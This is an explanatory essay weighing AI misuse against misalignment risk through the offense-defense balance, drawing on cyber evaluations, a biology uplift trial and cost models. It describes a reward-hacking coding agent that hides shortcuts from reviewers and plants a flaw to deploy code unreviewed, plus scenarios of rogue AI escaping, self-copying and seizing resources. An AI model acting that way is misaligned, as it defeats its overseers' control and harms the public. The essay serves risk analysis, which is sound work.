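# How the assumption that attack is cheaper than defense affects estimates of both AI misuse and AI misalignment risk

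## Misuse, misalignment and the argument that ranks misuse first

Debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) focus largely on two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself that leads it to pursue aims or take actions that its developer and its user did not want. The two dangers require different remedies, and funders of safety work have limited money, so it matters which danger is larger.

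People who rank misuse above misalignment commonly argue that attack is cheaper than defense and that AI will put the means of attack into many hands. Neither argument depends on the attacker being human. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control would also have the attacker's advantage, and a world with more AI would also contain more such systems. It is therefore uncertain whether these arguments favor either danger over the other.

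### What the terms cover

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. It defines misuse as a user's intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, such as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. This definition excludes a company that uses its own system against the public. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), a philosophical paper on the tension between the two risks, counts designers as well as users among the people who might misuse an AI. This wider definition is better suited to estimating total misuse risk.

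Nothing need go wrong with the machine in a case of misuse. It follows instructions, and the person who gives them can do more than before. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) this has a schematic formula:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person could do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the system, and $X$ is any outside access the assisted process has, such as access to a laboratory. Nobody has calibrated the function, and it leaves open whether the AI helps at all. Showing that it does, or that it makes some attack cheap, requires comparing the assisted person with an explicit baseline.

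A misaligned system can look like a good one for a long time. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that writes code and earns a reward in training each time human reviewers accept a change and deploy it. The program learns to seek acceptance, which is easier than writing good code, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Its developers like the results and give it more permissions and less supervision. It then slips in a flaw that lets it deploy code without review. It is now a rogue AI, a misaligned AI system acting outside human control (a single running system of this kind is also called an "uncontrolled agent"). Most misalignment never gets that far. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), lists dishonesty, laziness and disobeyed instructions among the failings of current models, and a model can show all of these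 while its operators can still switch it off.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more developers, more users and more running copies. Image generation proliferated quickly. OpenAI blocked users of its generator, DALL-E, from making pornography or pictures of famous people. Stable Diffusion followed as an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it, and people promptly used it to make both. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives this example and predicts the same sequence with far more dangerous abilities. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, says the best open-weight models have been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years.

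### Where carelessness fits

A careless developer builds or runs a capable AI system without adequate precautions but doesn't mean harm. For example, a start-up might give a barely tested agent access to its customers' networks because a rival has just done so. Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas by the kind of remedy each needs, and carelessness is not one of the four.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
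|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system takes actions that it "knows" the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without "knowing" that it will | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture |

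"Knowing" is used broadly here to mean that the reason for the harm lies somewhere in the system or its training. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap and leave gaps. A developer's carelessness can belong in any row of the table, since a developer can leave a dangerous ability unguarded, train a system badly, deploy it where it lacks vital information, or cut corners because competitors do.

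Other writers disagree about how to classify carelessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts reckless deployment as misuse. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that neither label fits. In his view, "accident" excuses people who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who got what he wanted, while the likeliest culprits are somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone for a large private gain. Several readers suggested simply asking whether the developers intended the outcome. By that test, if a would-be dictator's system escapes his control, the result is an unintended disaster, because his wishes made no difference to it.

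The readers' test works better for estimating risk if it is changed to ask who or what directs the harm when it happens. If a malicious user directs it, the case is misuse, even if a careless release gave them access to the system. If the system directs it in pursuit of its own aims, the case is misalignment. Carelessness then contributes to both estimates, so adding it as a separate item would count some disasters twice.

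Shah and colleagues think that mistakes without an adversary will rarely do severe harm, because defenses that withstand deliberate attack should also stop accidents. They see only two plausible exceptions, which are AI research that unknowingly produces a harmful technology and military settings where competition pushes people to deploy too soon. Their argument depends on how good the defenses are, which the assumption that attack is cheaper than defense puts in doubt.

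### Two kinds of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the word "misuse" covers two threats that should be analyzed separately. The first is that weak actors may gain offense-dominant capabilities, which roughly means that a defender must spend much more than an attacker to stay safe. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon that it could not design today. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce such a weapon without AI and failed. The second threat is that actors who are already strong may gain far more power over everyone else. For example, a head of government might use AI to stage a coup and keep power through total surveillance, or the chief executive of an AI company might make himself dictator.

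Only the risk from weak actors, such as terrorists, depends directly on attack being easier than defense and on AI spreading widely. If AI helped defenders as much as it helped terrorists, the terrorists' new abilities would do much less damage. Weak actors do not build frontier systems, so they can misuse only the systems that reach them. A coup from the top needs neither condition. It is dangerous because the plotters have an advantage over everyone else, which shrinks as others acquire comparable systems. The central misuse scenario in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's paper is of this kind, with a few people holding a monopoly, or nearly one, on an obedient AGI. For the same reason, Barak worries that restricting AI to trusted parties, a natural response to terrorism, may help concentrate power.

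The remedies also differ. A developer can train a model to refuse a stranger who asks for help with a pathogen. This training does much less against an executive or a government with full authority over the model. For those cases, Shlegeris suggests transparency, which makes it harder for a small group to conspire, and security against insiders.

Both terrorists and states could use bioweapons. Richard Ngo points out in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that most of the worst bioweapons probably come from militaries. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes model weights, so someone worried about states might want more open-weight models, because they help the defense. An argument about terrorists therefore doesn't justify ranking all misuse above misalignment.

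### The ranking argument

Put carefully, then, the ranking argument is about weak actors:

1. AI makes some catastrophic attacks cheap relative to defense.
2. The capability reaches many people.
3. A few of them want mass harm.
4. Catastrophe from misalignment needs a further, disputed premise: that AI systems will act against us.
5. So misuse is the larger risk.

Authors seldom lay out all five steps, but the LessWrong post comes close. It replies to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had posited a 15 percent chance that, if humanity develops AGI by 2070, it will go extinct or drastically curtail its future through loss of control. The post's author answers that capable systems will first be in the hands of a research group "and then rapidly in the hands of everyone ...", and that the real danger is "humans deliberately using power stupidly, selfishly or both".

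The author also makes a point about order. Systems good enough to help a murderer will arrive before systems good enough to escape, so humanity faces misalignment only if it has first survived misuse:

$$P(\text{misalignment catastrophe}) = P(\text{misalignment catastrophe} \mid \text{misuse survived}) \times P(\text{misuse survived})$$

On this reading the 15 percent is conditional on surviving misuse, and in a later comment the author puts the unconditional figure well below 5 percent. Multiplying by the chance of surviving misuse gives a figure that low only if that chance is under one in three. The author also relies on the hopes that work against misuse will make alignment easier and that serious misuse will slow AI research. A commenter replied that misuse would have to be existential in scale to spare humanity the later danger, and doubted that it would be.

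The economics writer Noah Smith ranked the risks similarly in 2026. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he places a robot uprising low on his list because robots are still crude and AI will need people to do physical work for years. He puts at the top a lone terrorist who strips the safeguards from a near-cutting-edge model and has it design a hundred viruses, then break into the world's automated laboratories to make them. He writes that slaughtering people this way "would not actually be very hard", though he adds that he is not a biologist and does not know whether the scenario is possible.

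Perhaps the plainest statement of premises 1 and 2 is in the essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*: AI can design cheap and highly lethal weapons, the price of the software will keep falling, and its spread would democratize mass destruction. Premise 1 holds more strongly in some fields than in others. Shah and colleagues judge that biology appears strongly offense-dominant, and that contagion and a fairly low barrier to entry make matters worse, though they call the size of AI's contribution very uncertain. Barak thinks that computer security probably favors defenders in the long run, because AI makes it cheap to fix bugs and lets a small organization afford round-the-clock security staff. He has no clear view on biology. The argument therefore rests mainly on biology.

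Premises 2 and 3 work together. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), if many people hold a tool that can do catastrophic harm, one of them may be enough to cause it. Suppose that one person in a hundred thousand would use such a tool for mass murder. The chance that at least one holder would do so is about 10 percent among ten thousand holders and nearly 100 percent among a million. But this rate is invented, and the historical record gives reason for caution about it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Alexander found that the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one. The same person has rarely had both the skill and the wish to carry out such an attack. AI might supply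 the skill, and the historical record is little help in estimating how often that would end in catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Nobody doubts that some people wish others harm, whereas the case that AI systems will turn on people is largely theoretical. It relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help a system achieve almost any final goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to seek them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the thesis against two objections. The first is that extreme power adds little to moderate power for most goals, and seizing it has drawbacks. They answer that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than humans, and that more power always helps with an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", which has no limit of time or place. The second objection is that training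 may produce competing habits, each triggered by a particular situation, instead of an overall goal to maximize. They answer that anything worth calling AGI would be able to plan, and that habits which survive training because they are useful may well include grabbing power. They claim only that the argument is credible, and they concede that a misaligned system with limited goals might pose a much smaller danger of takeover.

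Barak was somewhat reassured in July 2026 by the models he could observe, whose misalignment he calls "bounded." He means that a model may do a task badly or cheat at it, but by and large does not pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. He thinks this could change as systems improve. By April 2025, Shah and colleagues had found examples of systems learning the wrong goal, but none in which that goal was long-term. They rated the possibility of systems learning long-term wrong goals anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

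### What premises 1 and 2 do to the other estimate

Smith's comparison gives the human attacker engineered viruses, and the AI an army of robots or the power to shut down the software that runs the world's farm machinery. He thinks the viruses are the easiest of these, so he ranks the human as the greater risk. But that ease doesn't depend on the attacker being human. Barak retells a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which an AI system, Sable, escapes and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. If premise 1 is true, creating the virus is easy for Sable too. Smith also expects that people could use another AI to repair what a rogue one had broken, but he doesn't consider a similar defense against a terrorist.

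Alexander's ranking raises a similar question. Of open-weight models he writes that "more troubling is the risk from human misuse". Part of his reason is that if the closed systems are aligned, they will have six months to prepare for a dangerous open one, and the offense-defense balance should still favor the defenders after that. That head start should also help somewhat against human criminals, and he allows that other AI systems might protect their victims. He also separates the size of a danger from the case for acting early. He expects governments to react to the first AI-assisted hacks or poisonings, but he expects a superintelligent system to hide its intentions until it is ready, so he sees takeover as the risk that needs preparation in advance.

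These cases illustrate a general objection to the ranking argument, which is that premises 1 and 2 may raise the estimate for misalignment as well as the estimate for misuse. If defense is expensive, a rogue AI faces the same weak defenses as a terrorist. If capable systems spread, some end up with careless developers, and more copies run that might escape control. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the routes to an AI-assisted coup and to an AI takeover as largely the same: exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, manipulating people, and quickly seizing resources or infrastructure.

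Expert ratings of AI risks show the same overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Dangerous capabilities tied with competitive dynamics for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years under business as usual. The category covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident, while a separate category for weapons and cyberattacks covers cases that require a human to use the AI. These figures are averages of personal judgments, and they do not divide the 21.5 percent between human and machine attackers. But they suggest that much of the specialists' concern is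 about the capabilities themselves, whether a human or an AI uses them.

If the first two premises raise both estimates equally, the ranking depends on premises 3 and 4, which concern how many people with access want mass harm and how likely AI systems are to act against the people who run them. But the first two premises might raise one estimate more than the other. A rogue AI might find a given attack easier or harder than a terrorist does, and the spread of AI might add malicious users faster or more slowly than it adds careless developers.

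## What it means to say that attack is cheaper than defense

The first premise of the ranking argument, that AI makes some catastrophic attacks cheap relative to defense, is a claim about the offense-defense balance. The balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The idea comes from military studies, where it described how easily one state could seize another's territory. If an attack costs $1 million and stopping it costs $100 million, the defender must spend $100 for every dollar the attacker spends, and the field is offense-dominant. If stopping it costs $100,000, the defender spends ten cents per dollar and has the advantage.

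You can't tell which side is ahead from the price of an attack alone. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost also leaves out the damage prevented, the defender's budget and the number of attacks a defense stops. A government might pay $100 million to prevent $10 billion of damage, while a small hospital couldn't afford to. If that $100 million defense stops 200 attacks that cost $1 million each, the attackers have spent twice as much as the defender. A quoted ratio therefore means little without a specified attack, defender and number of attempts.

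### Four claims in one phrase

"Attack is cheaper than defense" can mean that an attack costs less than defending against it. People also use the phrase to mean that an attacker needs only one success while defenders must protect every target, that attacks take effect before defenders can respond, or that nobody can undo the harm. Only some of these claims may be true in a given field.

| Claim | Biology | Computer security |
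|---|---|---|
| Attack costs less | Plausible, but unmeasured | Disputed |
| One success is enough | Yes, once a contagious agent is loose | Yes, if any victim will do |
| Attack outruns the response | Yes, for new pathogens | Yes, where repairs come late |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Yes | Mostly no |

The claim about cost is the hardest to check. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, give a general reason to expect cheap attacks: exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. But data on actual prices are scarce. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations vary by six orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to compute a useful ratio of attack cost to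 defense cost for the whole field.

Even when defending a single target costs less than attacking it, defense can cost more overall if the attacker can choose among many targets. Protecting one company might cost $100,000 when an attack costs $1 million, but if the attacker will settle for any of a thousand companies, protecting them all costs $100 million. Lohn lists the attacker's need to succeed only once among nine arguments that computer security favors attackers. Among nine arguments that it favors defenders, he lists the attacker's need to get through every layer of defense.

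Whether the attacker has the advantage can depend on whether they need to reach a particular target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an attack commonly takes several actions, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 20 percent chance of catching each. The attacker then succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If the attacker tries twenty companies with the same defenses, the chance of at least one success is about 90 percent. An extortionist who will take anyone's money is therefore in a much better position than a spy who must reach one particular network.

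Biology is an extreme case because an outbreak in one city can spread to people everywhere. Before releasing a pathogen, however, an attacker has to complete many steps. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, think that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

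Contagion also explains why a biological attack can outpace the response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that cures for engineered pathogens take so long to develop that they would lag behind new threats, while the pathogen copies itself and spreads. Software defenders can respond much faster in principle, because a repair is only code. But operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unrepaired for years or decades, because some systems can't stop running for the update and others run programs whose developers have gone out of business.

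Whether harm can be reversed is separate from the cost ratio, because it concerns what happens after the defense has failed. A company can often restore its computers from backups, but nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic or recall the pathogen. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, though he thinks this view may undervalue long-running theft of information. He also accepts that a cyberattack could in principle set off a disaster in almost any other field. Defenders can learn from reversible harm. A bank that survives a breach can fix the weakness, but a society may not get a second try after an engineered pandemic.

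### How the balance changes as both sides invest

So far the ratio has looked like a fixed property of a field. An older definition treats it that way: if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, it must need $6 million to beat one who has spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, drop this assumption and let the ratio depend on how much the defender has spent:

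$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

The ratio divides the defender's investment, $D$, by the least the attacker can spend to reach a chosen level of success, $S^*$. $F(A,D)$ is the success an attacker who invests $A$ can expect. A larger ratio means an easier attack. The ratio can change with spending because defenses often work badly until they are nearly complete. A wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a full wall, since an invader can walk around it.

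Their main example is the search for flaws in software. The attacker wants zero days, which are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose the software has $N$ flaws, each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is then

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Take software with 100 flaws. If both sides spend 10 units, the attacker can expect 9 zero days. If both spend 50, it can expect 25. If both spend 90, the number falls back to 9, and if both spend 100, there are none left. Equal increases in spending therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. The cost ratio for a single zero day follows the same curve:

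| Defender's effort | Least effort for the attacker to expect one zero day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 100 | about 1 |

AI tools that find flaws more efficiently act like an increase in spending by both sides. The model doesn't show which part of the curve real software is on. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if their tools can find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appear. They note that automated tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as one another. This would favor the defender, because a flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero day.

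The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, where a small defending army leaves gaps in the front that a large one would fill. The pattern depends on what they call defensive saturation, meaning that a defender with enough money can cover every point of attack. Missile defense probably fails this condition, because interceptors packed around a ship would get in one another's way. In that case, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their condition suggests that the effect of more spending depends on the kind of defense. A vaccine covers one pathogen or family of pathogens, so an attacker can look for one it doesn't cover. Cleaner indoor air works against airborne pathogens in general, including new ones, so a society could plausibly come close to saturation with it.

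Models that include time give different results when AI helps both sides equally. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker finds it at a rate $ra$, where $a$ is its effort and $r$ is its discovery rate per unit of effort, and the defender finds it at a rate $m$. The attacker's chance of finding the flaw first is then $ra/(ra+m)$, which stays the same if both rates double. However, the time the attacker has to use the flaw before the defender repairs the damage may change. The defender's investment can also deter attacks, because an attacker has little reason to look for a flaw that the defender will probably find first.

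*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result with a model in which exploitation of a flaw grows until the defender finds and patches it. At first, the attacker's activity grows at a net rate of 0.15, while the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patches them at 0.20, giving an expected total of 34 exploits. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attacker's growth rate to 0.55 but the defender's discovery rate only to 0.50, and the expected total becomes infinite. Patching speeds up sixfold, to 1.20, but this doesn't help because the slower of the two defensive steps determines whether the total stays finite. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that helping both sides equally can still change the balance between them.

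All these results assume that defenders use the tools available to them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to organizations that lag behind in security. A company that barely invests doesn't reach the part of the curve that favors defense. An attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, however well the technology could protect a defender who used it.

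### Evidence from computer security

Evidence that attacks are getting easier tells us about the cost of attack, but not the cost of defense. The strongest such evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

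Progress was fast even between versions of a single model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10. In February 2026, AISI had used a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models beat that trend. Two months before Mythos Preview appeared, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI systems as unable to carry out long, multi-stage attacks reliably.

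These tests fixed the defender's effort near zero. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, and the network had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that attacking a small, poorly defended company is getting cheaper, which may be all that matters for such companies. But they do not show how much more an attacker would have to spend if the company defended itself, and AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It plans new tests with monitoring and real-time response, which would come closer to measuring the ratio.

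The best evidence that defenders gain from AI comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched real software for flaws. The organizers had planted some of the flaws, so they could count how many of these the systems missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one system found 77 percent of the planted flaws without human help, as well as others that nobody had planted. AISI reports a smaller success. In a two-week sprint, its staff used several frontier models to check the setup of a test version of its research platform for mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems.

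Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps interpret a score of 77 percent. If an attacker's tool found the same share independently, roughly 18 percent of the flaws would be known only to the attacker. If both sides ran the same tool and it found the same flaws each time, that share would be zero, provided that the defender repaired everything it found. We can therefore infer little about the ratio from the competition result unless we know how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. The result also doesn't measure how quickly places such as power stations repair flaws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors have the further handicap of struggling to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, which attackers don't need.

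### Evidence from biology

The largest public trial in biology tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

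That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a real benefit. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better at four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made participants do worse, to 2.62.

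The trial's results contrast sharply with those of written tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. People in the trial could also use o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. If so, AI could help a trained biologist much more than it helped these beginners, though experts still disagree about whether novices or trained biologists gain more.

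Taken at face value, a 1.4-fold benefit would cut the number of attempts needed for each success by about 30 percent. That reduction would barely matter if defense already cost a hundred times as much as attack. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants also did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps into one project, so the trial leaves out much of an attacker's cost.

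It also didn't measure the cost of defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several measures that could lower the damage from an attack, including screening of DNA orders, monitoring for new diseases, cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and AI might speed up work on some of them. But it doesn't give their prices or estimate how much a given attack would have to improve to overcome them. The main reasons to think biology favors attackers are that diseases spread and cures are slow to develop. These are good reasons, but AI's effect on the ratio of attack costs to defense costs remains unmeasured.

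### Is the concept too vague to use?

Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful idea at all. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful balance of technology, geography and human factors that affects how likely and how severe wars are. Lohn raises a similar doubt about computer security, where people use the term for money spent, damage done, the power to threaten a rival and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

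This is a strong objection to the claim that AI favors attackers in general, but a weaker one to a claim about a particular attack. Corsi and colleagues accept that one AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Someone who names all three can ask a clear question, such as what it would cost a city to withstand a new airborne virus made by a small group. Lohn argues that even if nobody can say which side is ahead, people can still ask whether AI will help one side more than it does now. He finds that the answer varies from one part of the field to another.

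The ranking argument can still hold after this narrowing, since it needs only one field in which catastrophic attacks are cheap to make and expensive to stop. But evidence from hacking then can't support the argument's claims about biology.

### Has the balance ever really shifted?

A skeptic can also appeal to history. Armies have repeatedly adopted new weapons and their enemies have adopted them too, yet military planners have long kept the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three soldiers for each defender at the point of attack. On this view, AI will probably help both sides and leave the balance roughly where it was.

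Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the common view that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance heavily toward defense by the First World War, and that the European powers recognized this only after years of attrition. The case shows that the balance can shift, but it also gives reason for caution about predicting the direction of the next shift, including the prediction that AI will favor attackers.

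History may also be a poor guide to technologies that people can copy. Armies grow slowly, so land wars offer few chances to see what happens when both sides increase their effort a hundredfold. Copying software costs very little, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the effects of scale to become much harder to ignore as conflict becomes more automated.

The danger can grow even if the ratio between the costs of defense and attack stays the same. Suppose AI cuts the cost of an attack from $10 million to $100,000, and the cost of stopping it from $100 million to $1 million. Defense still costs ten times as much as attack. A defender who buys the new protection is as safe as before against any one attacker, and for less money. But many more people can find $100,000 than $10 million, and everyone who hasn't yet bought the protection is exposed to all of them. A history of stable ratios is therefore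 only weak reassurance about terrorism, where the high cost of an attack may have been much of what prevented it.

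## How cheap attack raises the risk from rogue AI

A rogue AI would probably start out poor. It might have some stolen computing time and a few hacked bank accounts, while the people and AI systems trying to stop it would hold nearly everything else. Cheap attack would therefore help it for the same reason that it helps a terrorist. The argument runs as follows:

1. At some point, a capable AI system acts against the people who run it.
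2. Other AI systems and human institutions, which have far more resources, try to stop it.
3. If attack is cheap relative to defense, the rogue AI can cause a catastrophe with a small fraction of their resources.
4. So cheap attack lowers the capability at which a rogue AI becomes catastrophic.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the rogue AI controls a share $s$ of the world's resources, and the defenders control the rest and spend a fraction $d$ of it on stopping attacks. Let $R$ be the cost of defense divided by the cost of attack, and let $k$ be how much the rogue AI achieves with each unit of resources compared with the defenders. It gets through when $ksR$ exceeds $d(1-s)$, so the least capability it needs is

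$$k^* = \frac{d(1-s)}{sR}$$

The table gives this threshold for a rogue AI that controls a thousandth of the world's resources.

| Cost of defense per dollar of attack | Capability needed if defenders spend everything | Capability needed if defenders spend 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 9,990 times theirs | 100 times theirs |
| $1 | 999 times theirs | 10 times theirs |
| $10 | 100 times theirs | equal to theirs |
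| $100 | 10 times theirs | a tenth of theirs |

The numbers are invented, and the model holds the cost ratio constant, although Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the ratio can change as spending rises. Still, the results follow a clear enough pattern, in which the rogue AI has to be vastly more capable than its opponents if defense is cheap, but can succeed while less capable than they are if defense is very expensive and they are complacent.

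Cheap attack makes an AI system with bad aims more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't make systems more likely to have such aims. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a system goes rogue, and cheap attack raises the chance that it then causes a catastrophe from 5 percent to 50 percent. The overall risk rises tenfold, from 0.05 percent to 0.5 percent, but it can never exceed the 1 percent chance that a system goes rogue. Someone who thinks that chance is negligible can therefore accept that cheap attack multiplies the risk and still not be worried about it.

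### Would the defenders stop it?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that good AI systems would often fail to stop bad ones. This is contrary to the common argument that they would succeed because there will be many AI systems, most of them well behaved. He reasons that attack may be easier than defense, that people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and that the good AGIs may lack the resources they need. The surest defense is to keep bad AGIs from arising, which is a different job from fighting them.

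Only the first of these reasons is about the offense-defense balance. A distrusted defender would struggle even if defense took few resources, because it would lack permission to act. But the reasons also reinforce one another, since the more resources defense takes, the more power people must give the good AGIs, and the more trust that requires.

Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He sees more promise in extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs fight bad ones without being open to human correction, or building a huge defense system after an AGI has caused a disaster. He thinks people are unlikely to take any of these measures, partly because responsible developers would hesitate to use their systems so aggressively.

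He describes the attacker's advantages more concretely in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, an introductory post last revised in 2024. An out-of-control AGI can steal, lie, spread disinformation and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. It also doesn't have to win agreement among people with different beliefs and goals, as a good AGI working for a government or a group of companies would. And if nobody has learned how to control AGIs by the time they arrive, there may be no good ones for a while.

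A terrorist would also have most of these advantages, since a terrorist can steal and lie and needs nobody's approval. But Byrnes points out that, unlike a human, an AGI can copy itself onto other computers, which makes it hard to shut down. He also thinks an AGI would be more dangerous than a virus alone, because it could take command of military drones and hunt down the survivors of a plague.

The argument also assumes that the defenders know they are in a fight. Byrnes observes that the rest of Russia would have crushed Joseph Stalin in an open contest, yet Stalin took total control of the country. Hernán Cortés conquered much of Mexico although, by Byrnes's figure, the local population outnumbered his men 5,000 to one. Byrnes credits their success to strategy, charisma, deception and treachery. These cases are evidence that a small party can defeat a large one, but because neither man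 needed a weapon that was cheap to use and expensive to stop, they don't tell us whether attack is cheaper than defense. An AI system that was good at politics might take the same route even if defense were cheap.

### What a majority can copy

The defenders' advantage in resources helps them a great deal under some conditions, which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tries to work out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep 99 percent of the influence over the future.

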